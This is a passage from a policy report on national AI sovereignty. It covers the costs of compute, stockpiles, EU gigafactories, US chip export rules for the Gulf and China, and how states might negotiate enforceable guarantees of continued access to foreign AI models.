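At an assumed rent of €2 to €3 per chip-hour, a training run of 9 million chip-hours costs €18–27 million. The same calculation for Korea's A.X K1 gives 2.7 million chip-hours, or €5–8 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the European Commission's estimate that a data centre with 75,000 to 100,000 accelerators costs at least €4–5 billion, or about €50,000 per accelerator. The French developer Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 for a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia accelerators, which is nearly the same price per accelerator. The factory figure comes from TSMC's $65 billion budget for its first three plants in Arizona.

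Moving from a hosted model to a state's own servers is the cheapest step and brings most of the gain in survival time. It raised the hypothetical tax authority's survival time from zero to 365 days. Training its own model would not have extended that, because downloaded weights run just as long as weights trained domestically. A state needs other reasons to train a model, such as serving a language that foreign developers neglect, knowing what went into the training data, or keeping people who could build the next version if foreign releases stopped.

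Before paying for a further layer, officials should ask whether a stockpile would cover the same gap. In the earlier example, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators that needed 700 lasted a little under four years without replacements. At the same failure rate of 9 per cent a year, lasting six years would take

700 ÷ 0.91⁶ ≈ 1,233 accelerators

The extra 233 chips would cost about €12 million. A chip factory costs more than a thousand times as much and would still need Dutch machines. But a stockpile only protects a service at its present size. If demand doubled every year, the state would need more than 1,233 chips after about ten months.

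### National programmes compared

| Programme | Money and chips | What it removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Apertus) | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s, on a public supercomputer | Foreign developer, undisclosed training data | Nvidia |
| South Korea | About $390 million pledged | Foreign base models | Nvidia |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, more than 38,000 accelerators | Foreign data centres for many researchers and start-ups | Mostly American chips |
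| France (Mistral) | 13,800 Nvidia GB300s | American developer and operator | Nvidia |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion and at least 600,000 accelerators, announced only | Nothing yet | American chips, perhaps American anchor customers |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s each in the first approvals | Shortage of computing power at home | American chips, licences and often operators |

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It was well behind the best commercial models from the start. Its advantage is that the developers published the training code and documented the data so that others can reproduce it. An importing state can therefore inspect both the weights and the training data, as the successful teams in the auditing experiment did. That is rarely possible with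 a Chinese or American open-weight model.

South Korea has been the strictest about what counts as home-made. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for computing power and funding, with regular evaluations to narrow the field. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud because its model's image-processing component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule makes sense if the aim is to have engineers who can build every part, but it does much less for continuity, since Alibaba could not have taken those weights back.

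India has focused more on access. The government approved ₹10,372 crore for its AI mission in March 2024, and it subsidises accelerators that private operators in India rent out at an average of about ₹65 an hour, or less than a dollar. It also gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100s to train models for Indian languages, and Sarvam presented the models in February 2026. Those accelerators would keep running if foreign cloud services were cut off, but a refusal to supply replacement chips would affect nearly all of them.

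France has relied on a private company, Mistral, which trains its own models. According to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, Mistral now runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. The state contributes mainly as a customer. Agence Europe reports that France will order €100 million of computing capacity for its administrations, researchers and hospitals from whichever gigafactory the EU selects in France. That order may do more for continuity of service than a subsidy of the same size, because it gives public bodies a claim on specific machines.

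### Europe's gigafactories

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package of two proposed laws, on chips and on cloud and AI, and two strategies, on open source and on digital technology in energy. In the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), its president, Ursula von der Leyen, says the package is needed to keep hospitals, energy grids and services running.

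Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. These sums are mainly targets for what public and private investors might spend together. The only modest figure is €2 billion over seven years for open source.

The gigafactories are the most concrete part of Europe's plans for computing power. The call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026 and covers up to seven sites. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The €30 billion headline figure combines €10 billion from the EU and its member states with €20 billion they hope to attract from investors.

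The EU's own share can be reconstructed from the limits per site in Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026):

- **First phase:** 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
- **Second phase:** 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

The €10 billion consists of €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion that member states have to contribute to match it. The EU has committed only €1 billion of its share. The other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which governments have not yet agreed. Even with matching national money, about €2 billion of the €30 billion was reasonably firm when the call opened.

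Public bodies promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but they will not pay for construction. The EU cannot commit more than 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Investors therefore have to finance the site first and find other customers for most of its capacity. This protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, but it makes the sites harder to finance.

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers. The absence of early offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia often submit in the last days. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, but kept the December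 date for the larger sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC JU expects to select consortia in early 2027 and operations to begin within 18 months of selection, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). On that timetable, the sites should be running by about the second half of 2028.

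The chips will still come from America, as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. In a trade framework of August 2025, the EU also agreed to match American security requirements for access to sensitive technology (Nextgov, *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales*, 2025). CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* warns that such requirements could bring back something like the unequal tiers of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, with access depending on whether Washington trusts a particular site.

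The tender also allows large cloud companies from outside Europe to act as anchor customers, and the services they run in a gigafactory may fall outside the tender's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the companies big enough to fill the sites are likely to be the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. Bidders must present a plan to diversify their customers over time. Beyond that plan, a ministry that intends to rely on a gigafactory should ask for a contractual right to its share of the machines if the largest customer leaves.

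### What the Gulf states accepted in return for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and electricity to build quickly, and they have obtained large numbers of American chips by accepting American conditions. The US government has serious reasons for these conditions. It fears that China could obtain advanced chips from the Gulf or use them remotely, and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, used to have close ties to Chinese suppliers.

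The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 stripped out Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and U.S. governments unveiled plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42 leads the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), but its American partners matter more for continuity. OpenAI announced that G42 would build the first large project there, Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

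The first big approvals came in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the export-control bureau BIS would monitor compliance. The statement does not list the requirements. In February 2026 G42 built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications.

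If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the 35,000 approved would draw 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the power capacity of the campus's first phase. The UAE therefore had to keep Washington satisfied to fill the rest.

In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences with a list of approved recipients. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

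| Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No end date, but state-owned companies and contractors are excluded |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |
| Anyone else in the UAE | May apply, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days |

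Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, not only the buyer. A UAE ministry can therefore import accelerators for its own use, but may need a licence if a state-owned company will receive and run them. American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

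G42 and Core42 can keep their status beyond April if they become American companies or if BIS approves a new application. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but G42, its national champion, still has no permanent access to chips.

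If the approval lapsed or BIS withdrew it, G42 would need licences for new shipments and for transfers of controlled chips within the UAE, which could include spare units. The rule does not provide for switching off installed accelerators, so those that G42 runs itself would presumably keep working until too many had failed, unless the unpublished security conditions provide otherwise.

At sites run by Oracle, Microsoft or another American company, a cut-off could come much faster, because the US government could order the operator to stop serving a customer. If a sale made G42 an American company, it would be subject to such orders too. The sale would secure G42's supply of chips, but a ministry renting from G42 would then risk losing service overnight instead of seeing it slowly decline. Before relying on such a provider, the ministry should keep enough accelerators under its own staff's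 control to run its essential services.

Politics could also change the terms. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. BIS cites the UAE's help in a recent military operation. It issued the rule without a public comment period and could tighten it the same way.

### China's attempt to supply itself

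China has its own models, clouds, chip designers and chip factories, which makes it the fullest test of self-sufficiency so far. Few states could match its spending. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

Chinese AI chips have gained market share quickly in China. The market research firm IDC estimates that Chinese makers supplied about 41 per cent of the AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025, while Nvidia supplied about 55 per cent. Part of that gain came from American export controls and the Chinese government's pressure on buyers, so it does not show that customers preferred the chips. The United States has since loosened its controls somewhat. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China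 case by case, rather than presuming they will refuse them.

An importing state that only wants to run models on domestic chips has an easier task than one that also wants to train them, as the experience of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. It kept using Ascend for inference. Huawei's chips could run DeepSeek's V4 models from their release in April 2026, but DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited its service until Huawei could deliver newer systems.

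Manufacturing is the main limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. It has to expose each wafer more times with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet produced working chips with it. China's government was aiming to do so by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

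Memory is nearly as big a problem. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has announced its own version, and the Chinese company CXMT is developing another.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and drew about 3.9 times the electricity. Each calculation therefore took about 2.3 times as much energy. China has plenty of electricity, but McNeil cites a Commission report that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in China or the United States. The extra electricity would therefore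 cost European buyers far more than Chinese buyers.

A state that bought Ascend chips would depend on Huawei for firmware, drivers and repairs, and on Beijing for export permission. Its engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology. China's handling of rare earths and Nexperia gives little reason to expect more restraint from Beijing than from Washington.

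Buying some Chinese chips alongside American ones would reduce the chance that one government could disable both. A state gets this benefit only if its staff have tested the same model on each kind of chip and each cluster can run the essential services alone. For a close American ally, the political harm from the purchase, which Malaysia experienced, may outweigh the benefit.

### The case against self-sufficiency

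The most common complaints about building at home are cost and duplication. Tanner and colleagues warn that national projects can leave governments with stranded or underused investments and split the market into incompatible systems. Investment in model training is especially at risk, since a state can spend €25 million on a model and find a better one free to download a year later. But €25 million is little for a national government, and the engineers trained on the project remain useful after the model is out of date. These points would not justify a €5 billion data centre that had no customers.

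Running models on a domestic site gives the importing state more time to respond to a cut-off, even if the chips are imported. A foreign government that can stop a hosted model within hours would need several years to wear down a domestic cluster by refusing to replace parts that break. In that time, the importing state can negotiate or find another supplier. Critics are still right that "sovereign" sites are full of imported chips, and governments that promise independence because they have such a site are misleading their citizens.

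The US State Department has called sovereignty a trap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put the argument more gently in Delhi in February 2026, telling governments that real sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology. American officials have an obvious interest in selling American technology, and the June 2026 withdrawal showed what can happen to a state that follows their advice. But their argument is strong against the common policy of requiring public bodies to use a weaker domestic model every day.

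Suppose the tax authority replaced its hosted model with a domestic one that did 90 per cent as much useful work. It would lose the equivalent of

0.10 × 365 = 36.5 days of work a year

If an 18-day cut-off has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the authority would lose an average of only 0.9 days a year with no fallback. At the high estimate of 22 per cent, it would lose about 4 days a year. The authority would do better to use the best model it can get and keep the domestic one ready as a fallback. The calculation changes if the domestic model is as good for the task, as it may be in a language that foreign developers neglect, or if the work is too sensitive to send abroad.

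*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) argues that if many states build their own AI at once, the expense and the appeal to national security will concentrate AI in state-backed institutions, push military uses ahead of medicine and climate research, and make each country's fear of the others self-fulfilling. This worry is plausible for the largest powers, but it applies less to Apertus or a ministry's eight-accelerator server, because neither threatens anyone.

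Frazier distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every part of the stack is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of it. He also proposes that states agree to share AI technology by default and justify any decision to withhold it. This gives states that cannot afford strong sovereignty a reason to pool their resources. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies.

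Pooling makes most sense for training, because a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. Five states that shared a €25 million training run would pay €5 million each, and each could keep a copy of the weights. Computing power is harder to share, because two ministries cannot use the same accelerator at the same time and would probably both want it during a cut-off.

The gigafactories are already a pooling project, and eighteen EU states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together. The delay for the smaller sites shows one drawback of pooling, which is that everyone may have to wait for the slowest national budget. Partners that pool their money can also still depend on the same supplier. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes G42's agreement to install a supercomputer in India, but the machine's chips come from Cerebras, an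 American company.

A shared site also makes the other members newly dependent on the state that hosts it. In a crisis, that government might reserve the machines for its own hospitals and armed forces. Members should agree in advance how to divide capacity in an emergency, and each should keep enough accelerators at home to run the shared model for urgent services.

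## Negotiating guarantees of access

Keeping accelerators and model weights at home gives an importing state time if access is cut off, but it doesn't provide the newest American models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, even for a country as well equipped as Britain. They recommend that importing states, alone or in groups, seek standing assurances of access from the supplier state, like those some states already have for energy and defence supplies.

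### What a guarantee has to contain

A general promise of "reliable access" would have changed nothing in June 2026. The terms of a guarantee have to be specific enough that both governments would know if either had broken them.

The first things to ask for are notice and a wind-down period, during which existing customers keep the service. The United States has already granted such periods, giving Huawei's suppliers 90 days, TSMC 120 and companies serving the International Criminal Court 180. A request for 30 days for a hosted model would therefore be modest.

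A guarantee of access is hardest to grant during a safety scare. If attackers can use a model to break into hospitals, no responsible government will leave it running for another month. A workable clause would let the supplier state immediately block the dangerous function, such as writing exploits, while customers it has already vetted keep access to everything else. The filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 suggests this is technically possible, although it also blocked some harmless requests.

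The supplier state should also publish the grounds on which it may restrict a model and consult allies before restricting one. Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so a foreign government could neither dispute it nor offer to fix the problem.

An exemption for hospitals, power companies and other critical users works only if the supplier can recognise them, so they need separate accounts registered in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers build such schemes for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. But, as with nationality checks, sorting customers more accurately would also make it easier to cut off those without an exemption.

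The importing state needs the right to keep running software it has already received, under a licence that does not expire and with no duty to delete the software. The supplier state must also face a penalty for breaking the guarantee, such as paying compensation or losing a benefit it receives in return.

### What governments have obtained so far

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the June order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats who described a possible exemption from the ban for a limited number of "trusted partners". The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that the talks were mainly with Lutnick, and that the partners could be countries or companies. A ministry would benefit if the partners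 were countries, but perhaps not if they were companies. The exemption that Lutnick granted on 26 June covered only American companies and federal agencies.

President Emmanuel Macron of France also discussed access with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). But the part of the leaders' joint statement reported in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* only asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron expected progress on access within weeks, the G7 Research Group notes. Access returned within weeks because Washington settled with Anthropic, but no scheme for allied governments is known to have followed.

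The EU tried again when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June. Reiners reports that guarantees of access to advanced chips and models were the main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, when he went to Washington to sign. He returned without even an informal guarantee. France had dropped its objections to joining after receiving informal assurances, but these covered only export policy. Members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines.

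The *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms a "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies, so a stronger promise in the text would have been hard to enforce. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members. Bean defends the grouping while listing the usual criticisms, including that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

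Since then Washington has asked more of its partners. In August a draft American letter warned 35 signatories of Pax Silica or a related AI statement that they could not also join China's rival framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). In November the United States proposed turning the initiative into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected that the definitions were vague and that the pact could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

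Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration in mid-November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. No EU state signed. The declaration sets up five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its reported terms would help keep technology from leaking out of the group but include no promise of continued supply to members.

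Some states are making bilateral arrangements. In October the United States and Italy presented a Trusted Tech Accelerator, and *Per Helberg l'Italia è un partner strategico nella Pax Silica americana* (Rossi, 2026) describes it as a way to turn Pax Silica into industrial projects. The same month, the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership. It could not itself guarantee access to American models, but Reiners expects it to strengthen their bargaining power and help them explore alternatives to American AI.

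The July 2026 rule on chips for UAE government agencies comes closest to a written right of access, but the US government can change it on its own.

### The American position and the European reply

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that governments are wrong to seek their own national clouds and AI models. He imagines forty governments each paying for both, in markets too small to sustain either. They would end up with copies of last year's technology while American companies invented the next generation. He would rather have trusted countries combine their strengths, with one supplying computing power and another minerals or talent. He thinks a country should own the knowledge that its firms and institutions build up by using AI.

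His example is 5G. The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment, so American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the networks.

Helberg is right about the waste, but Reiners objects that he does not address why Europe wants sovereignty. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Macron's answer is that European governments cannot build on models that might be switched off overnight. The 5G example also supports the Europeans, because Washington paid to remove Huawei's equipment. It was willing to depend only on foreign suppliers it trusted. In its June 2026 memorandum, it demands that nobody disable its own military AI without approval, and allies are asking for something similar.

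Washington still has reasons to withhold a guarantee. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Helberg said in July the June curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. A firm guarantee could delay the withdrawal of a model that turned out to be dangerous, and a guarantee to two dozen countries would cover those with the weakest security. These are good reasons for narrow emergency exceptions, but they don't explain why Washington refused even an informal assurance about ordinary use. Reiners argues that guaranteeing access would serve American interests by giving Europeans less reason to turn to Chinese open-weight models.

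### What a company can promise

Companies have been more willing than governments to offer guarantees. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to promptly contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost in court.

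The first promise is most useful when an order is legally weak and leaves time for a hearing. When an order is lawful and takes effect immediately, the company will stop the service first, as Anthropic did, and its only quick remedy is to ask a judge to suspend the order.

American export law makes it difficult to challenge a cut-off in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for suing federal agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, as the customer who sued in June did. Litigation can also be slow. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic waited almost six months for its summary judgment in California. A promise to litigate may therefore shorten a year-long cut-off, but would probably not help with one that lasts 18 days.

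The stored code addresses the case in which Microsoft loses. To run it, a partner would also need engineers who know the code, the keys that sign updates, and enough servers. American export rules also apply to American software abroad, so an order could forbid the partner to use the copy in Switzerland. Washington would find it harder to punish a European company than Microsoft, but the threat can be enough, as it was for the Dutch provider that dropped the International Criminal Court.

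An AI service also needs model weights, and Microsoft cannot deposit another developer's weights without that developer's permission. A government should ask which models the deposit includes, how old the copies are, and when a partner last rebuilt a working service from them. If nobody has ever rebuilt one, the deposit adds nothing to the survival time in the inventory.

An article in Lawfare is too harsh in calling the "sovereign cloud" offers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google disingenuous, because they contain a promise the customer can enforce in court. But the promise is only to make an effort, so a company can keep it in full while the service stays off.

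### Making a cut-off costly

An importing state that supplies something scarce can threaten to withhold it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's chip factories as strengths that could help win enforceable guarantees. China has shown that such threats can work. After it announced wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

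The Netherlands would find it harder to do the same. If Washington cut Dutch ministries off from American models, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for machines bound for chip factories in Arizona. But those factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, so the refusal would do them little harm for many months. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would harm them sooner, but ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop the company's production in return.

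If the dispute spread to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it would also harm the Taiwanese government, which had done nothing to the Dutch. With fewer ASML machines, TSMC would eventually make fewer Nvidia accelerators for everyone, including European data centres. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) treats the Dutch ban on selling ASML's best machines to China as a sign of European weakness, because Europe does not control the security thresholds behind it.

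The EU's formal tool for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, is slow and narrow. In force since December 2023, it lets the EU retaliate against a country that uses trade or investment measures to force a change of policy. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about two more to decide whether it amounts to coercion. The June 2026 order would not have qualified, since it demanded nothing from any European government.

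An importing state can also gain leverage by making the supplier's companies depend on it. ICLE's *Bolted to the floor not written in the clouds*, a commentary from an American law and economics centre, argues that more computing capacity in Europe would strengthen its hand in negotiations over access to the best models. If American companies own much of that capacity, they will lose money whenever Washington stops them from serving Europeans, and they will lobby against such restrictions. Europe need not threaten anyone, so there is little risk of escalation. But lobbying takes weeks, and this approach makes Europe more dependent on the same companies. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* accepts this and warns that excluding American providers from sensitive public work would deprive Europe of the best technology where it matters most.

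Importing states therefore do better to use their counter-leverage before a crisis, to obtain a guarantee, than during one. Most have nothing as scarce as ASML's machines, so they would have to bargain as part of a group that includes a state with such an asset.

### Whether a promise holds in a crisis

The main objection to such guarantees is that no sovereign state will keep a promise that endangers its security. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and seized Crimea twenty years later. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that assurances are never fully credible, which is why Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with the United States. They think the problem is worse in AI because private companies own the models and have obligations to their shareholders as well as to their government.

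Some guarantees of access have survived a crisis. In 1975 the United States agreed to let the Soviet Union buy up to 8 million tonnes of grain a year. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter stopped the sale of a further 17 million tonnes in January 1980, but let the guaranteed 8 million go ahead. Congress strengthened the protection in 1982 with a law that bars the president from stopping farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except in a declared national emergency or a war. American farmers wanted that law because they had lost customers through the embargo. AI companies with customers abroad have a similar interest, and could be an importing state's most useful allies in Congress.

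A promise also does not have to be certain to be worth having. Suppose the tax authority's supplier state grants a 14-day wind-down, and a dispute like that of June 2026 ends 18 days after the order. If the supplier state keeps its promise, the hosted model is unavailable for 4 days instead of 18. If h is the chance that it does, the expected number of lost days without a fallback is

4h + 18(1 − h)

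If the supplier state keeps its promise half the time (h = ½), the expected number of lost days is 11. With the usual assumptions of a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing access and €200,000 for each lost day, the promise reduces the expected loss from €180,000 a year to €110,000, so it is worth €70,000 a year to this one service.

The calculation assumes that negotiators work as fast while the service is still running as they would after it stops. If they hurry only once it has stopped, the wind-down postpones the 18 days but doesn't shorten them. Staff can still use the wind-down to start the fallback.

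Shared procedures help even when they are not binding. The United States has non-binding security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen allies, under which each side can ask the other to prioritise its defence orders. These arrangements are useful because the two sides have agreed beforehand whom to call and what to send. In June 2026, an ally with a registered list of hospitals and a named contact at the Commerce Department could at least have asked for an exemption on the first evening.

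### Contract and treaty terms

The model terms below run from those an importing state could enforce by itself to those it could not enforce at all.

| Model term | How the importing state would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer may keep and run every delivered version, without further permission or licence checks | It already has the copy | No updates, and many developers will not hand over weights |
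| If the service stops for any reason, including a government order, a bank in the customer's country pays a fixed sum per day | It claims from the bank | Pays money but does not restore the service |
| The supplier reports any order within an hour, where the law allows, and keeps stored data available for 90 days | It sues the supplier at home | The order may forbid both |
| The supplier contests the order in court and asks for its suspension | It sues the supplier at home | The service may stay off throughout the case |
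| By statute, new export controls do not affect existing contracts for 90 days, except for a specific, published danger | A supplier or customer sues in the supplier state | The legislature can repeal it |
| By regulation, named public bodies need no licence | It relies on the published rule | The agency can withdraw it |
| By treaty, the supplier state consults first, exempts registered critical users and accepts arbitration | It takes agreed countermeasures after a ruling | Rulings are slow, and the supplier state may plead national security |
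| In a joint declaration, the governments affirm reliable access | It can't | Depends on goodwill |

The bank guarantee has to mention government orders explicitly because supply contracts usually excuse a company that stops for that reason. Covering the tax authority's losses of €200,000 a day for 18 days would require a payment of €3.6 million. If the chance of this happening is 5 per cent a year, the fair price is €180,000 a year, the same as the expected loss. The guarantee would give the authority certainty about its budget, but it would still need a fallback to answer taxpayers.

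The exceptions in the statute and the treaty need the most careful drafting. Trade agreements usually let a state do what it considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States maintains that it alone can judge when this exception applies. An exception for any "national emergency" would be almost as broad, since dozens of declared emergencies are in force in the United States at any time. A narrower clause would require the supplier state to name the dangerous capability, limit the restriction to that capability where possible, and let the restriction lapse after 30 days unless the government renews it and gives its reasons.

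A small state can ask for the first four terms in its next procurement, without waiting for diplomacy. Several states buying together would have a better chance of getting them, and could use the same wording when they approach Washington about the remaining terms.
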